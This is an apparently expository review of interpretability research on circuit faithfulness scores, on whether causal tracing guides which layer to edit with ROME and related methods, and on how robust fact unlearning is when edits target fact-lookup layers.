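Q and F can also disagree because Q depends only on the top answer. The invented example below has two prompts and two circuits of equal size. The numbers are the probabilities of the model's top answer, and the remaining probability goes to one alternative.

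| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | F | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.55 | 0.99 | | |
| Circuit A | 0.49 | 0.99 | −0.004 | 50% |
| Circuit B | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.091 | 100% |

Geng and colleagues would count this as a misranking, because F gives circuit A the better score. But the model's answer on prompt 1 was nearly a tie, and circuit A's outputs are very close to the model's on both prompts, so B isn't obviously the better explanation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a small change near a tie can flip an answer, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without using its mechanism. Their results show that F is an unreliable guide to agreement on new prompts, particularly for choosing between similar circuits, but not how often F gives the better score to a circuit with the wrong mechanism.

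### Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even a perfect score would not show that a circuit is the only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated this with their copying task, in which the model reads five unrelated words, a target word and ten other words, then reads the first five words again and has to predict the target. In each of the five Pythia models, they ran ACDC on four ranges of word frequency and a mixture of all four. They ran each search three times, with different words each time, which gave the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

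The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. In the largest model, overlap averaged 0.385 for searches in the same frequency range and 0.366 for searches in different ranges. If two circuits are the same size, an overlap of 0.366 means that each contains only about 54 percent of the other's edges.

The circuits nevertheless worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. When the researchers tested a circuit on words from a different search in the same frequency range, its accuracy averaged 99.0 to 101.7 percent of the original, depending on the model. They also added the edges that ACDC had selected for only one frequency range to the edges common to all the ranges. This improved accuracy in the other ranges 81 to 97 percent as much as in the range the edges came from. In models with at least 160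 million parameters, the edges that appeared in three or more of the five conditions were enough to achieve nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

To check that these tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the starting token, the model had to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.21 on average, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a real difference, at least in a small model with two clearly separate rules.

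The researchers found a similar pattern on a subject–verb agreement task, though they ran fewer tests. They did not study factual recall or models above 1.4 billion parameters. Factual recall could behave differently, because recalling Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's may depend on different stored information even when the same heads extract both.

### Keeping edges or whole components

In the same experiments, how researchers defined what is inside a circuit had a large effect on its faithfulness score. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry the model's normal signals. In source-level evaluation, all of a component's outgoing edges carry normal signals if the search selected at least one of them.

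Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the small set of edges common to all five conditions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, these edges alone gave an accuracy of about 12 percent. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, to about 97 percent. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. The increase would have to be much smaller for a complete ACDC circuit, which already does well with its own edges.

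The number of extra edges can be large. For one InterpBench task, the published circuit has 30 edges. To reproduce how the benchmark runs it, Geng and colleagues had to keep all 587 outgoing edges of its components.

Keeping whole components does not always raise the score. On IOI, Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they replaced individual edges than when they replaced whole heads. This may be because they measured the logit difference, which rises when a test cuts an edge that works against the right answer. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a related risk. If a search can remove many important components at once, it can choose ones whose effects cancel, and so get almost any desired result from a very small circuit.

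### Circuits with proofs

All the scores so far come from a finite set of prompts and replacements. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural network verifier to prove that a circuit stays close to the model over a whole continuous region. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a given region. They define two guarantees, where δ is the largest difference they allow:

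- **Input robustness:** with fixed replacements, |circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within a small distance of the chosen examples.
- **Patching robustness:** for each chosen example x, |circuit(x) − model(x)| ≤ δ for every set of replacements that some input in the region could produce.

For input robustness, they join the model to a copy of the circuit, give both the same input, and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the model and the circuit get separate inputs, and the model supplies the replacements for the circuit. Patching robustness directly addresses one of Miller and colleagues' concerns, because the result no longer depends on which replacements a researcher sampled, although it still depends on the region the researcher chooses.

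Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network combines six components with ⊕:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Identical components cancel, so the network's output is always x₂.

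| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

In the locally minimal example, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out, so removing them together does no harm, but a search that tests one removal at a time would keep both. The table also shows that proofs do not guarantee a unique circuit, because v₁ alone and v₂ with v₄ are both faithful circuits but share no components.

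The experiments used vision models that are standard test cases for verifiers. The proven circuits stayed faithful throughout the chosen regions, while tiny changes could break circuits found by sampling. Nobody has shown that the method works on a language model of the size used for editing facts. Verifiers can in principle give exact answers for piecewise-linear networks, but the softmax in attention is not piecewise linear.

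The number of proofs is another obstacle. Testing each of Pythia 1.4B's 80,581 edges once would take about one proof per edge, or roughly 80,000, and guaranteeing local minimality could take up to the square of that number, about 6.5 billion. A faster search would need only about 17 proofs, but it guarantees just one essential edge. A proof about small changes to the input also might not cover the change from "Michael Jordan" to "Babe Ruth", since their token vectors may be far apart.

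### Hand-traced circuits

Most of these problems also affect hand-traced circuits. All the language-model circuits that Miller and colleagues tested were hand-traced, and their scores changed with the replacement, the token positions and the method of averaging. Geng and colleagues found that F could misrank a hand-traced circuit against an automated one. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, this happened in 42.4 percent of comparisons with EAP-IG's circuits and 5.6 percent with EAP's. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* raises the concern that the exact formulas for all three of Wang and colleagues' tests, including completeness and minimality, can give counterintuitive results even though the tests sound reasonable in words.

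A person tracing a circuit by hand may also find only one of several that work, and another team might have chosen different backup heads for IOI. But a hand-traced account usually includes a description of what each group of heads does, which may remain correct if one similar head replaces another. Researchers can also check its intermediate steps directly, as they did for the fact lookup stage in the athlete prompt, so the account depends less on the faithfulness score than a list of edges from ACDC does. The patching experiments used to trace the mechanism can still distort the context.

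### Changing one circuit when several work

If several circuits can produce an answer, changing one of them may leave the answer intact, as with heads A and B in the earlier example. But a second circuit that works alone may not be able to take over while other components are active. In the toy network, v₂ and v₄ together give the right output when everything else is off. Yet removing only v₁ from the full network makes the remaining components cancel, so the output is always 0.

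The copying experiments look more like the toy network in this respect. When Bayat Makou and colleagues disabled all the edges of one circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to 0 percent for 69 of the 75 circuits. For the other six it was at most 0.44 percent, or one prompt in 225. The other circuits didn't preserve the behaviour, probably because they shared many of the disabled edges. The researchers say their results are consistent with several independent routes but do not establish that any exist. Establishing that would require targeted disabling of several circuits.

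Factual recall may be less fragile, since McGrath and colleagues measured self-repair on factual prompts. The only way to find out is to disable the chosen components in the full model and check whether it still gives the answer. A high faithfulness score can't replace this check, because it comes from the opposite experiment, in which the circuit is left intact and everything else is disabled.

The risk is greatest when changing only a small part of one circuit. In the copying task, about 90 percent of the edges that ACDC selected for only one frequency range appeared in just one of its three searches. Suppose one search on the athlete prompt returns the lookup layers and a late head, and a second returns the same layers and a different head. Editing the first head might leave the second able to extract "basketball", so the layers that both searches found are a better place to start.

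Even if a circuit's edges are correct, they don't show how far an edit will spread. Editing usually changes the weights of a whole component, such as an MLP layer, which affects everything that reads from it. If a circuit contains 3 of a layer's 40 outgoing edges, an edit to that layer can still alter the signal on all 40.

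## Does causal tracing tell an editor which layer to change?

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing together with an editing method that relies on it. Because their average traces pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, they proposed writing new facts into one of these layers. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well.

### What a rank-one edit does

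Their method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. An MLP layer contains two weight matrices. The first helps to turn the residual stream into a vector called the key, and the second, W, turns the key into the value that the layer adds back to the stream. ROME changes only W. To make the model answer "golf" for Michael Jordan, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on about 50 short random passages that end in "Michael Jordan", and average the keys at "Jordan". Call the result k.
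2. Search by gradient descent for a layer output v at "Jordan" that makes the model answer "golf". The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Michael Jordan is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k into v, while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The change to W is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix.

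To see what C does, suppose a layer holds facts about only two athletes, Jordan with the key (1, 0) and Ruth with the key (0.2, 1). The edit has to change Jordan's value by (−4, 4), 4 less for "basketball" and 4 more for "golf". Without C, the update is the column (−4, 4) times the row (1, 0), which also shifts Ruth's value by (−0.8, 0.8). With C calculated from these two keys, the row becomes (1, −0.2). Multiplying it by Jordan's key still gives 1, but multiplying it by Ruth's key gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so Ruth's value stays the same. A real layer handles far more subjects than a key has entries, so ROME can reduce the changes to other subjects' values but not eliminate them.

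Tracing only helps choose the layer and the token. The search in step 2 accounts for all the later layers, so an editor can use it at any layer to look for a vector that produces "golf".

### Why the first results looked like confirmation

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of about 22,000 false statements to insert into a model, such as a new country for a city. Each comes with rewordings and with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should not change. They edited 2,000 facts in GPT-J, one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one for 99.9 percent of the original prompts and 99.1 percent of the rewordings. The true answer was still more likely for 78.9 percent of the prompts about similar subjects, down from 83.0 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was as effective on the original prompts, but it left the true answer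 more likely for only 10.3 percent of the prompts about similar subjects.

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the last subject token, and its edits carried over best to rewordings when made at layer 18, close to the causal tracing peak at layer 15. They took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

Using an attribution method to choose a location did not guarantee a successful edit. Knowledge neurons, a method that scores single MLP neurons by integrated gradients, made the new answer more likely than the old one for only 28.7 percent of prompts on GPT-2 XL. The new answer was already more likely for 22.2 percent of prompts before any edit. The small improvement may be due to how the method rewrites the weights of the neurons it selects, rather than which neurons it selects.

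MEMIT, a later method from the group that developed ROME, edits many facts at once. Hase and colleagues explain that when MEMIT edits a single fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the change over several layers.

### Checking one fact at a time

The match between layers 15 and 18 compares two averages, so it doesn't show whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, and MEMIT a range of layers around it. But the traces of many facts peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. (The exact peaks depend partly on the restoration window. A window of ten favours layer 5 over layers 1 to 4, and smaller windows move some peaks towards the two ends of the model.)

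If tracing finds the best place to edit, ROME should do better at layer 6 on the facts with a large tracing effect there. Hase and colleagues measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer, so an edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so facts with a stronger effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

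They then repeated the edits at layers spread across the model and used linear regression to predict the rewrite score. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for.

| Used to predict the score | R² |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Choice of layer | 0.947 |
| Both, with a separate tracing slope for each layer | 0.948 |

Once the regression included the layer, adding the tracing effect explained another 0.1 percent of the variation.

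### Five editing problems

A trace might be the wrong guide for inserting a false answer, so Hase and colleagues tried four other problems closer to what tracing measures. They used ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five MLP layers with a limit on how far each weight could move. The example prompt in the table is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The percentages are shares of the variation in rewrite scores.

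| Problem | Aim of the edit | Explained by layer alone, across the four methods | Largest gain from adding tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2% |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gave when noise hid the subject | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5% |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3% |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1% |
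| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even with noise on the subject | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2% |

Tracing added almost nothing for fact erasure, although this is the closest of these tasks to unlearning and the one where a fact's location might be expected to matter most. It helped most with fact forcing, which has little practical use but is almost the same task as tracing, since both involve restoring the right answer from a noised subject. The gain of 3.2 percent came from fine-tuning five layers at once. Even then, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

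The same conclusion held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, and with zero ablation of MLP layers instead of tracing. A separate analysis covered the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. If tracing had failed only because most facts are spread across the model, it should have done better on these, but it added only 0.2 percent for ROME.

### Carrying a fact and changing it

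Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are used to solve different problems. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact as it processes the prompt, while editing depends on where changing the weights has the most useful effect on the output. For Michael Jordan, a trace might show that restoring layer 17 brings back "basketball". But an edit at layer 6 can add a signal for "golf" that the later layers don't outweigh, and an edit at layer 20 can override what the earlier layers wrote.

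Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that any middle layer would serve equally well. If that conjecture is right, the location of the old fact shouldn't restrict where an editor can put the new one, so the weak correlation is less surprising. Hase and colleagues still see a puzzle, because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones, and arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage.

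A successful edit at a layer is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact. ROME succeeds at layer 6 even on facts whose causal traces peak ten or more layers later. This weakens a common check on localization, in which researchers edit the components they have found and often treat success as evidence that they found the right ones.

Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing. It drew attention to the last subject token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens, though they point out that nobody had tested this choice fact by fact. They limit their conclusions to short English prompts, models of up to 6 billion parameters, and the methods they tried. All the localization methods they tried measure effects on the output, so the results leave open whether another kind would be a better guide.

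### How much was there to predict?

A more basic problem is that nearly all the edits worked. ROME's average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last. That leaves little difference between layers for any localization method to predict.

This also changes the meaning of the R² of 0.947 for the choice of layer. Suppose that seven layers average 0.98, the last averages 0.05, and scores at each layer vary by 0.073, which is the typical error that Hase and colleagues report for this regression. The averages are invented, but they fit the published results:

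variance between layers = (7/8) × (1/8) × (0.98 − 0.05)² = 0.0946

variance within layers = 0.073² = 0.0053

R² = 0.0946 / (0.0946 + 0.0053) = 0.947

A single layer where editing fails is enough to produce the whole figure, so the finding that layer choice matters far more than tracing may mostly reflect ROME's failure at the last layer.

But the ceiling can't explain all of the negative results. On rewordings, the choice of layer left most of the variation in ROME's scores unexplained. It accounted for only 27.9 percent, and tracing added 2.4 percent. For tracing reversal with ROME, the layer accounted for 29.4 percent and tracing added 1.5 percent. Some of the remaining variation may be noise, and Hase and colleagues did not estimate how much. They also tuned each editing method at layer 6, which may have favoured that layer.

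The safest conclusion is that tracing one fact gives almost no help in choosing which layer to edit for that fact. The regressions are weaker evidence on whether tracing averaged over many facts can pick a good layer for all of them, because they attribute any average difference between layers to the layer itself.

### Fine-tuning in 160 places

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, looked at many more locations, though without tracing any facts. Earlier editing experiments had usually trained a model on one fact until it learned it, then moved on to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues first switched to going through the whole set of facts repeatedly, as in normal training. With one existing fine-tuning method, this raised the success rate on 1,000 edits from 75.3 to 99.7 percent in Llama 3 8B, and from 41.1 to 100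 percent in Mistral 7B. So some of fine-tuning's poor reputation as an editing method came from the order of training, not the choice of weights.

They then compared locations in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 7B. In each of Llama 3's 32 layers, they separately tuned the whole layer, all of its attention, its whole MLP, or one of the two main MLP matrices. This gave 160 locations, and they trained each on 1,000 facts from zsRE, a dataset of factual questions. Nearly all the locations, including those in attention, reached near-perfect success on the original questions. Success was most stable when they tuned the second MLP matrix, which is the one ROME edits, and less stable when they tuned a whole layer, all of its attention or its whole MLP.

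The locations differed more on two other measures. Edits carried over to reworded prompts best when made in early layers, around 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General ability, which Yang and colleagues tested with mathematics, general knowledge and translation, declined less after edits to later layers. Tuning more of a layer at once helped edits carry over to rewordings, while tuning a single matrix did less damage to other abilities.

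Yang and colleagues gave priority to general ability, reasoning that more varied training examples could improve performance on rewordings. They chose these locations:

| Model | Location |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Second MLP matrix, layer 22 |
| Mistral 7B | Whole of layer 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Second MLP matrix, layer 6 |

An editor who cared more about how the edit handles reworded prompts might have chosen an early layer in Llama 3 instead. The choice depends on which kind of failure matters more, which causal tracing can't determine.

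They take their results as evidence that parts throughout the model can acquire knowledge. The results concern where a model can learn a new answer, but they do not show that the old answer was stored in all these places or that any of the edits removed it.

### Golden layers

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) measured how much an editor could gain by choosing a layer separately for each fact. They edited each fact at every layer and recorded the best result, then found the single layer that did best across the dataset, which they call the golden layer. The difference between the best results for each fact and the golden layer's results is the most that perfectly localizing each fact could add. They used R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, on GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

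The difference in accuracy on the original prompt was 0 to 1.3 percentage points on CounterFact and 0.1 to 2.3 on zsRE. It was largest on WikiBio, a dataset of longer biographical statements, where it reached 6.4 points in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma. These figures are probably too high, because picking the best of several dozen attempts afterwards also selects results that were good by chance. Perfect tracing of individual facts could therefore have improved most of these edits only slightly.

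Choosing a good layer for the whole dataset mattered more. On WikiBio in Gemma, the layer chosen by causal mediation analysis (causal tracing) gave 68.2 percent accuracy, while the best fixed layer gave 85.4 percent.

Datta and colleagues propose a cheaper way to choose the fixed layer, called layer gradient analysis. For each layer, they calculate how the loss on the old answer and the loss on the new answer would change with the layer's weights, and multiply the two:

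score of a layer = sum over sample facts of (gradient for the old answer) · (gradient for the new answer)

They edit the layer with the highest score, after excluding outliers. The score is high when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. For example, a layer with gradients (3, 1) and (2, 2) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8, while a layer with (3, 1) and (−1, 3) scores 0.

They justify this by showing that a high score guarantees that a small change to the weights can install the new answer. But in their derivation, the size of the smallest such change depends only on the gradient for the new answer, so that gradient alone is the more direct guide. When they tested it alone on WikiBio, they selected an equally good layer in Llama 2 and Gemma but a much worse one in GPT-2 XL. The case for including the old answer therefore depends on experiments, and on this dataset only the GPT-2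 XL result supports it.

The table compares layer gradient analysis with causal tracing and random choice on zsRE. The random rows are averages over three layers. Locality is the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same, and the last column covers questions that need one further step of reasoning from the new fact. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Layer chosen by | Original question | Rewording | Locality | One further step |
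|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 85.4 | 59.2 | 97.0 | 47.8 |
| | Causal tracing | 96.7 | 74.7 | 96.1 | 48.4 |
| | Layer gradients | 98.5 | 81.5 | 95.4 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Random | 95.8 | 81.2 | 98.9 | 56.5 |
| | Causal tracing | 95.9 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 58.3 |
| | Layer gradients | 96.3 | 89.9 | 99.3 | 59.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Random | 82.0 | 76.9 | 79.9 | 44.7 |
| | Causal tracing | 85.8 | 70.4 | 94.2 | 49.9 |
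| | Layer gradients | 95.4 | 88.0 | 77.4 | 52.0 |

Averaged over the four columns, choosing the layer by tracing beats choosing it at random in all three models. Averaged traces therefore seem to carry some information about which layer to edit, even though the trace of a single fact carries almost none. This is weak evidence, however, because the comparison uses only three random layers and one dataset, and one random layer near the end of the network could lower the random average considerably. In Gemma, tracing also does worse than random choice on rewordings.

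Layer gradients have the highest average in each model, but in Gemma, edits at the layer chosen by gradients also changed far more unrelated answers than edits at the traced layer. In other tests, the advantage was small or absent. In GPT-2 XL, layer gradients improved the overall score by an average of 1.94 percent over tracing across editing methods, though tracing did better on WikiBio with one of those methods. On a dataset of recent facts, tracing was slightly ahead in Llama 2, and an older method that uses only the gradient for the new answer was slightly ahead in GPT-2 XL.

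### Trying the layers directly

These experiments identified the best layers by making the edits and measuring the results. An editor can run this kind of layer sweep without knowing how the model recalls facts. They edit a sample of facts at each layer in turn, score the results, and use the best layer for the remaining facts.

Datta and colleagues found that a small sample of facts is often enough to choose which layer to edit. On WikiBio in GPT-2 XL, a sweep over about 30 facts selected layer 19, which was also the best layer on the remaining facts. Its accuracy was 82.6 percent, compared with 74.8 percent for the layer chosen by gradients and 68.9 percent for the one chosen by tracing. The chosen layer usually worked on other kinds of facts too. Selecting it on a different dataset lowered accuracy on the original prompt by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. The choice did not transfer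 between models, so each model needs its own sweep.

Tracing is not always much faster than a sweep of every layer. Datta and colleagues found that it sometimes took about as long, while layer gradients were roughly 30 to 60 times faster. In Hase and colleagues' GPT-J experiments, editing 652 facts at eight layers took about eight hours on one GPU, and running one localization method on the same facts took about twelve. At those speeds, sweeping all 28 layers with 100 facts would take a little over four hours, and tracing those facts would take just under two.

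Park and Jo (2026) used both approaches in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. Park and Jo traced two such models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and ordinary models of the same size. In all of them, the trace pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token.

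Park and Jo then used MEMIT to edit 500 CounterFact facts at a time, varying the token and the range of layers. The last subject token worked best in both diffusion models, consistent with the trace, and performance dropped sharply at tokens after the subject. Edits succeeded over a broad range of layers. The best range overlapped with the traced one but did not match it exactly, so they chose the layers for each model by direct measurement.

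Editing at the right location was not enough when the new answer was several tokens long. The diffusion models often failed to produce such answers because the edit had been fitted to a completely blank answer and not to the partly filled ones that occur during generation. Park and Jo recovered much of the lost performance by including partly filled answers when they calculated the edit, while keeping it in the same layers.

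A sweep can pick a poor layer if it maximizes the wrong measure. Datta and colleagues found that the last layer of GPT-2 XL had the best locality, probably because edits there hardly change anything. A sweep that scores only the new answer doesn't check whether the old one is still in the weights. Someone trying to remove a fact would have to score each layer on removal itself, for example with a relearning test, which means retraining the edited model once for every layer in the sweep.

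## What happened when automated and hand-traced locations were compared directly?

Hase and colleagues tested only localizations that measure effects on the output, and they judged edits by the answers to the original prompt and its rewordings. Guo and colleagues changed both the localizations and the tests. They ran one training procedure on different parts of a model, some chosen by output tracing and others by looking for the fact lookup stage. Then they tried to recover the old answer with multiple-choice questions, partial retraining and probes.

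### Models, facts and budgets

The experiments use Google's Gemma-7B and Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Most earlier work on factual recall used GPT-2 or Pythia, but smaller models often can't express a fact in more than one format. If a model could never answer multiple-choice questions about athletes, its failure to answer one after an edit is no evidence that the edit removed the fact.

The sports tasks change the answers for 16 athletes, 64 athletes or every player of one sport. Guo and colleagues also ran an editing task on CounterFact, in which they replaced 16 or 64 true answers with false ones. They used only facts to which the model gave a probability above 50 percent, of which there were 2,170 for Gemma-2-9B.

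For each task, they separately trained four sets of components: the MLP layers of the lookup stage, the components with the highest causal tracing scores, those with the highest attribution patching scores, and a random selection. All four sets contain the same number of weights. For CounterFact in Gemma-2-9B, the lookup layers are 11 of the model's 42 MLP layers and contain 1.13 billion weights. They also trained two much larger baselines, every MLP layer and the whole model.

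The training loss has three parts:

loss = λ₁ × (forget loss) + λ₂ × (loss on facts to keep) + λ₃ × (loss on ordinary text)

For unlearning, the forget loss is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of the old answer. The loss is 4.6 when p is 0.99 and 0.01 when p is 0.01, so training stops lowering p once the old answer is unlikely. Maximizing the model's error on the old answer would keep lowering p, and could make "basketball" less likely than in a model trained without any mention of the player. For editing, the usual training loss on the new answer replaces the forget loss.

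### Choosing the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues used probes to identify each athlete's sport, and the probes' accuracy rose fastest in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models. In Gemma-7B, the researchers also replaced the outputs of all attention heads after layer 7 with averages. The probes were still almost as accurate, so the later heads supply little of the information about the sport.

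This method doesn't work for CounterFact, because a probe needs a few fixed categories and the answers there are too varied. They used path patching instead, in two rounds:

1. Patch the direct path from each attention head and MLP layer to the final output. The components with large effects make up the extraction mechanism.
2. Patch the path from each MLP layer to the extraction mechanism, and measure the change in the logit difference. The MLP layers with an effect above 0.02 make up the lookup stage.

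An MLP layer may pass the second round without directly favouring the answer, because the extraction heads depend on what it writes. In Gemma-2-9B, the procedure selected layers 3 to 5, 7 to 10 and 14 to 17.

### Removing basketball

The best-known result comes from removing knowledge of basketball from Gemma-7B. The first column of the table gives the share of basketball players for whom the model still answers "basketball" on the prompt format used in training. The options in the multiple-choice question are football, baseball, basketball and golf. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, used here to check general ability.

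| Weights trained | Basketball, original format | Basketball, multiple choice | Other sports, original format | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |
| No localization | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
| Random | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |

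Training the components that attribution patching selected stopped the model from ever giving "basketball" in the original format, but the model still chose the right option on 77 percent of the multiple-choice questions. Testing only the original format would have made the removal look perfect. Training the lookup layers instead lowered the multiple-choice figure to 11 percent.

Training the whole model did almost as well, at 20 percent. The lookup location gained 9 percentage points over that baseline on multiple choice and about 2 on MMLU. The large gap in the table is between output tracing and every method that trains all the lookup layers.

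The 11 percent score is below the roughly 25 percent that a model would get by guessing if it had only lost the fact. All the players in this test play basketball, so a model that avoided the word "basketball" would score low even if it had forgotten nothing about them. Guo and colleagues trained on 80 percent of the basketball players and tested on the other 20 percent, so the removal had spread to players who were not in the training data. That is useful for removing a whole sport, but it suggests that training weakened something the players share, and it is little evidence about erasing one player's sport.

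### Changing individual answers

The first version of the paper includes three editing tasks. It tested only Gemma-7B on sports and only Gemma-2-9B on CounterFact. Each cell in the table shows how often the model still gave the old answer in the original format, followed by how often it chose the old answer in multiple choice.

| Weights trained | All basketball players to golf | 16 athletes to golf | 16 CounterFact facts |
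|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.000 / 0.815 | 0.447 / 0.895 | 0.000 / 0.944 |
| Causal tracing | 0.028 / 0.866 | 0.586 / 0.945 | 0.000 / 0.481 |
| Fact lookup | 0.035 / 0.257 | 0.001 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.295 |
| Random | 0.018 / 0.839 | 0.883 / 0.875 | 0.000 / 0.651 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 / 0.363 | 0.001 / 0.166 | 0.000 / 0.390 |
| No localization | 0.000 / 0.376 | 0.354 / 0.155 | 0.000 / 0.411 |

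The comparison for the 16 athletes is not quite fair. Both output-tracing edits failed even on the training prompts, so their poor multiple-choice scores partly reflect that failure. On the other two tasks, every edit worked in the original format, and editing the lookup layers still gave the lowest multiple-choice scores.

On CounterFact, the model gave the old answer to 3.2 percent of reworded prompts after the causal tracing edit and 3.5 percent after the lookup edit. The two edits differed clearly only on the multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues consider multiple choice the more informative test, since the answer to a reworded prompt is still the same string and the model may extract it by the same route.

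For the later version, they extended the experiments to all three models and averaged the results. They had found that the best learning rate depended heavily on which weights they trained, so they tuned it separately for the lookup layers, causal tracing and no localization, without using multiple-choice or relearning results. After this, all the localizations did about equally well in the original format. But when the task was to give 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, editing the lookup layers made the model choose the new answer in multiple choice over 40 percentage points more often than the other methods did.

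But in the later task most like the basketball removal, changing a whole sport to golf, most localizations performed about equally, and the lookup layers were only slightly ahead. Guo and colleagues reprint the basketball table with the same numbers as in the first version, so it appears to describe Gemma-7B alone, before the tuning. The table's gap of more than 65 points between attribution patching and fact lookup is therefore a poor estimate of the gap to expect when changing all the facts about one sport.

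The tuning also led to different weights on the loss for the new answer. When editing 64 athletes in Gemma-7B, Guo and colleagues used a weight of 5.0 for the lookup layers and 0.1 for causal tracing. In Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing had the larger weight, 5.0 against 1.0, so this difference can't account for an advantage that appears in both models. They reused the causal tracing settings for attribution patching instead of tuning it separately.

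In the abstract of the final version (ICML 2025), Guo and colleagues also claim fewer unintended side effects than the baselines. The evidence for this is weaker than for robustness. On CounterFact, MMLU scores after the six edits in the table above ranged only from 0.682 to 0.692. Accuracy on prompts about similar subjects was lower after the lookup edit (0.733) than after training the whole model (0.746). MMLU scores differed more when the edits changed athletes' sport to golf. They were about 0.61 after training the lookup layers and 0.57 after training either all the MLPs or the whole model.

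### Retraining on half the athletes

Guo and colleagues ran Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger's relearning test on the models they had changed to associate athletes with a wrong sport. They retrained the models on the correct sports for half of those athletes, for 20 steps, using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the existing weights.

Retraining recovered up to 63 percent of the withheld sports when the original edit had used causal tracing, and about 20 percent when it had used the lookup layers. With 64 edited athletes, that would be up to about 20 of the 32 withheld athletes, compared with about 6.

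One would expect this if the causal tracing edit had mainly damaged the extraction stage. The same heads extract the sport for many athletes, so retraining on Michael Jordan's sport could repair a head that also extracts Babe Ruth's. An edit in the lookup layers changes what the model retrieves for each name, so relearning Jordan's sport should do less to restore Ruth's.

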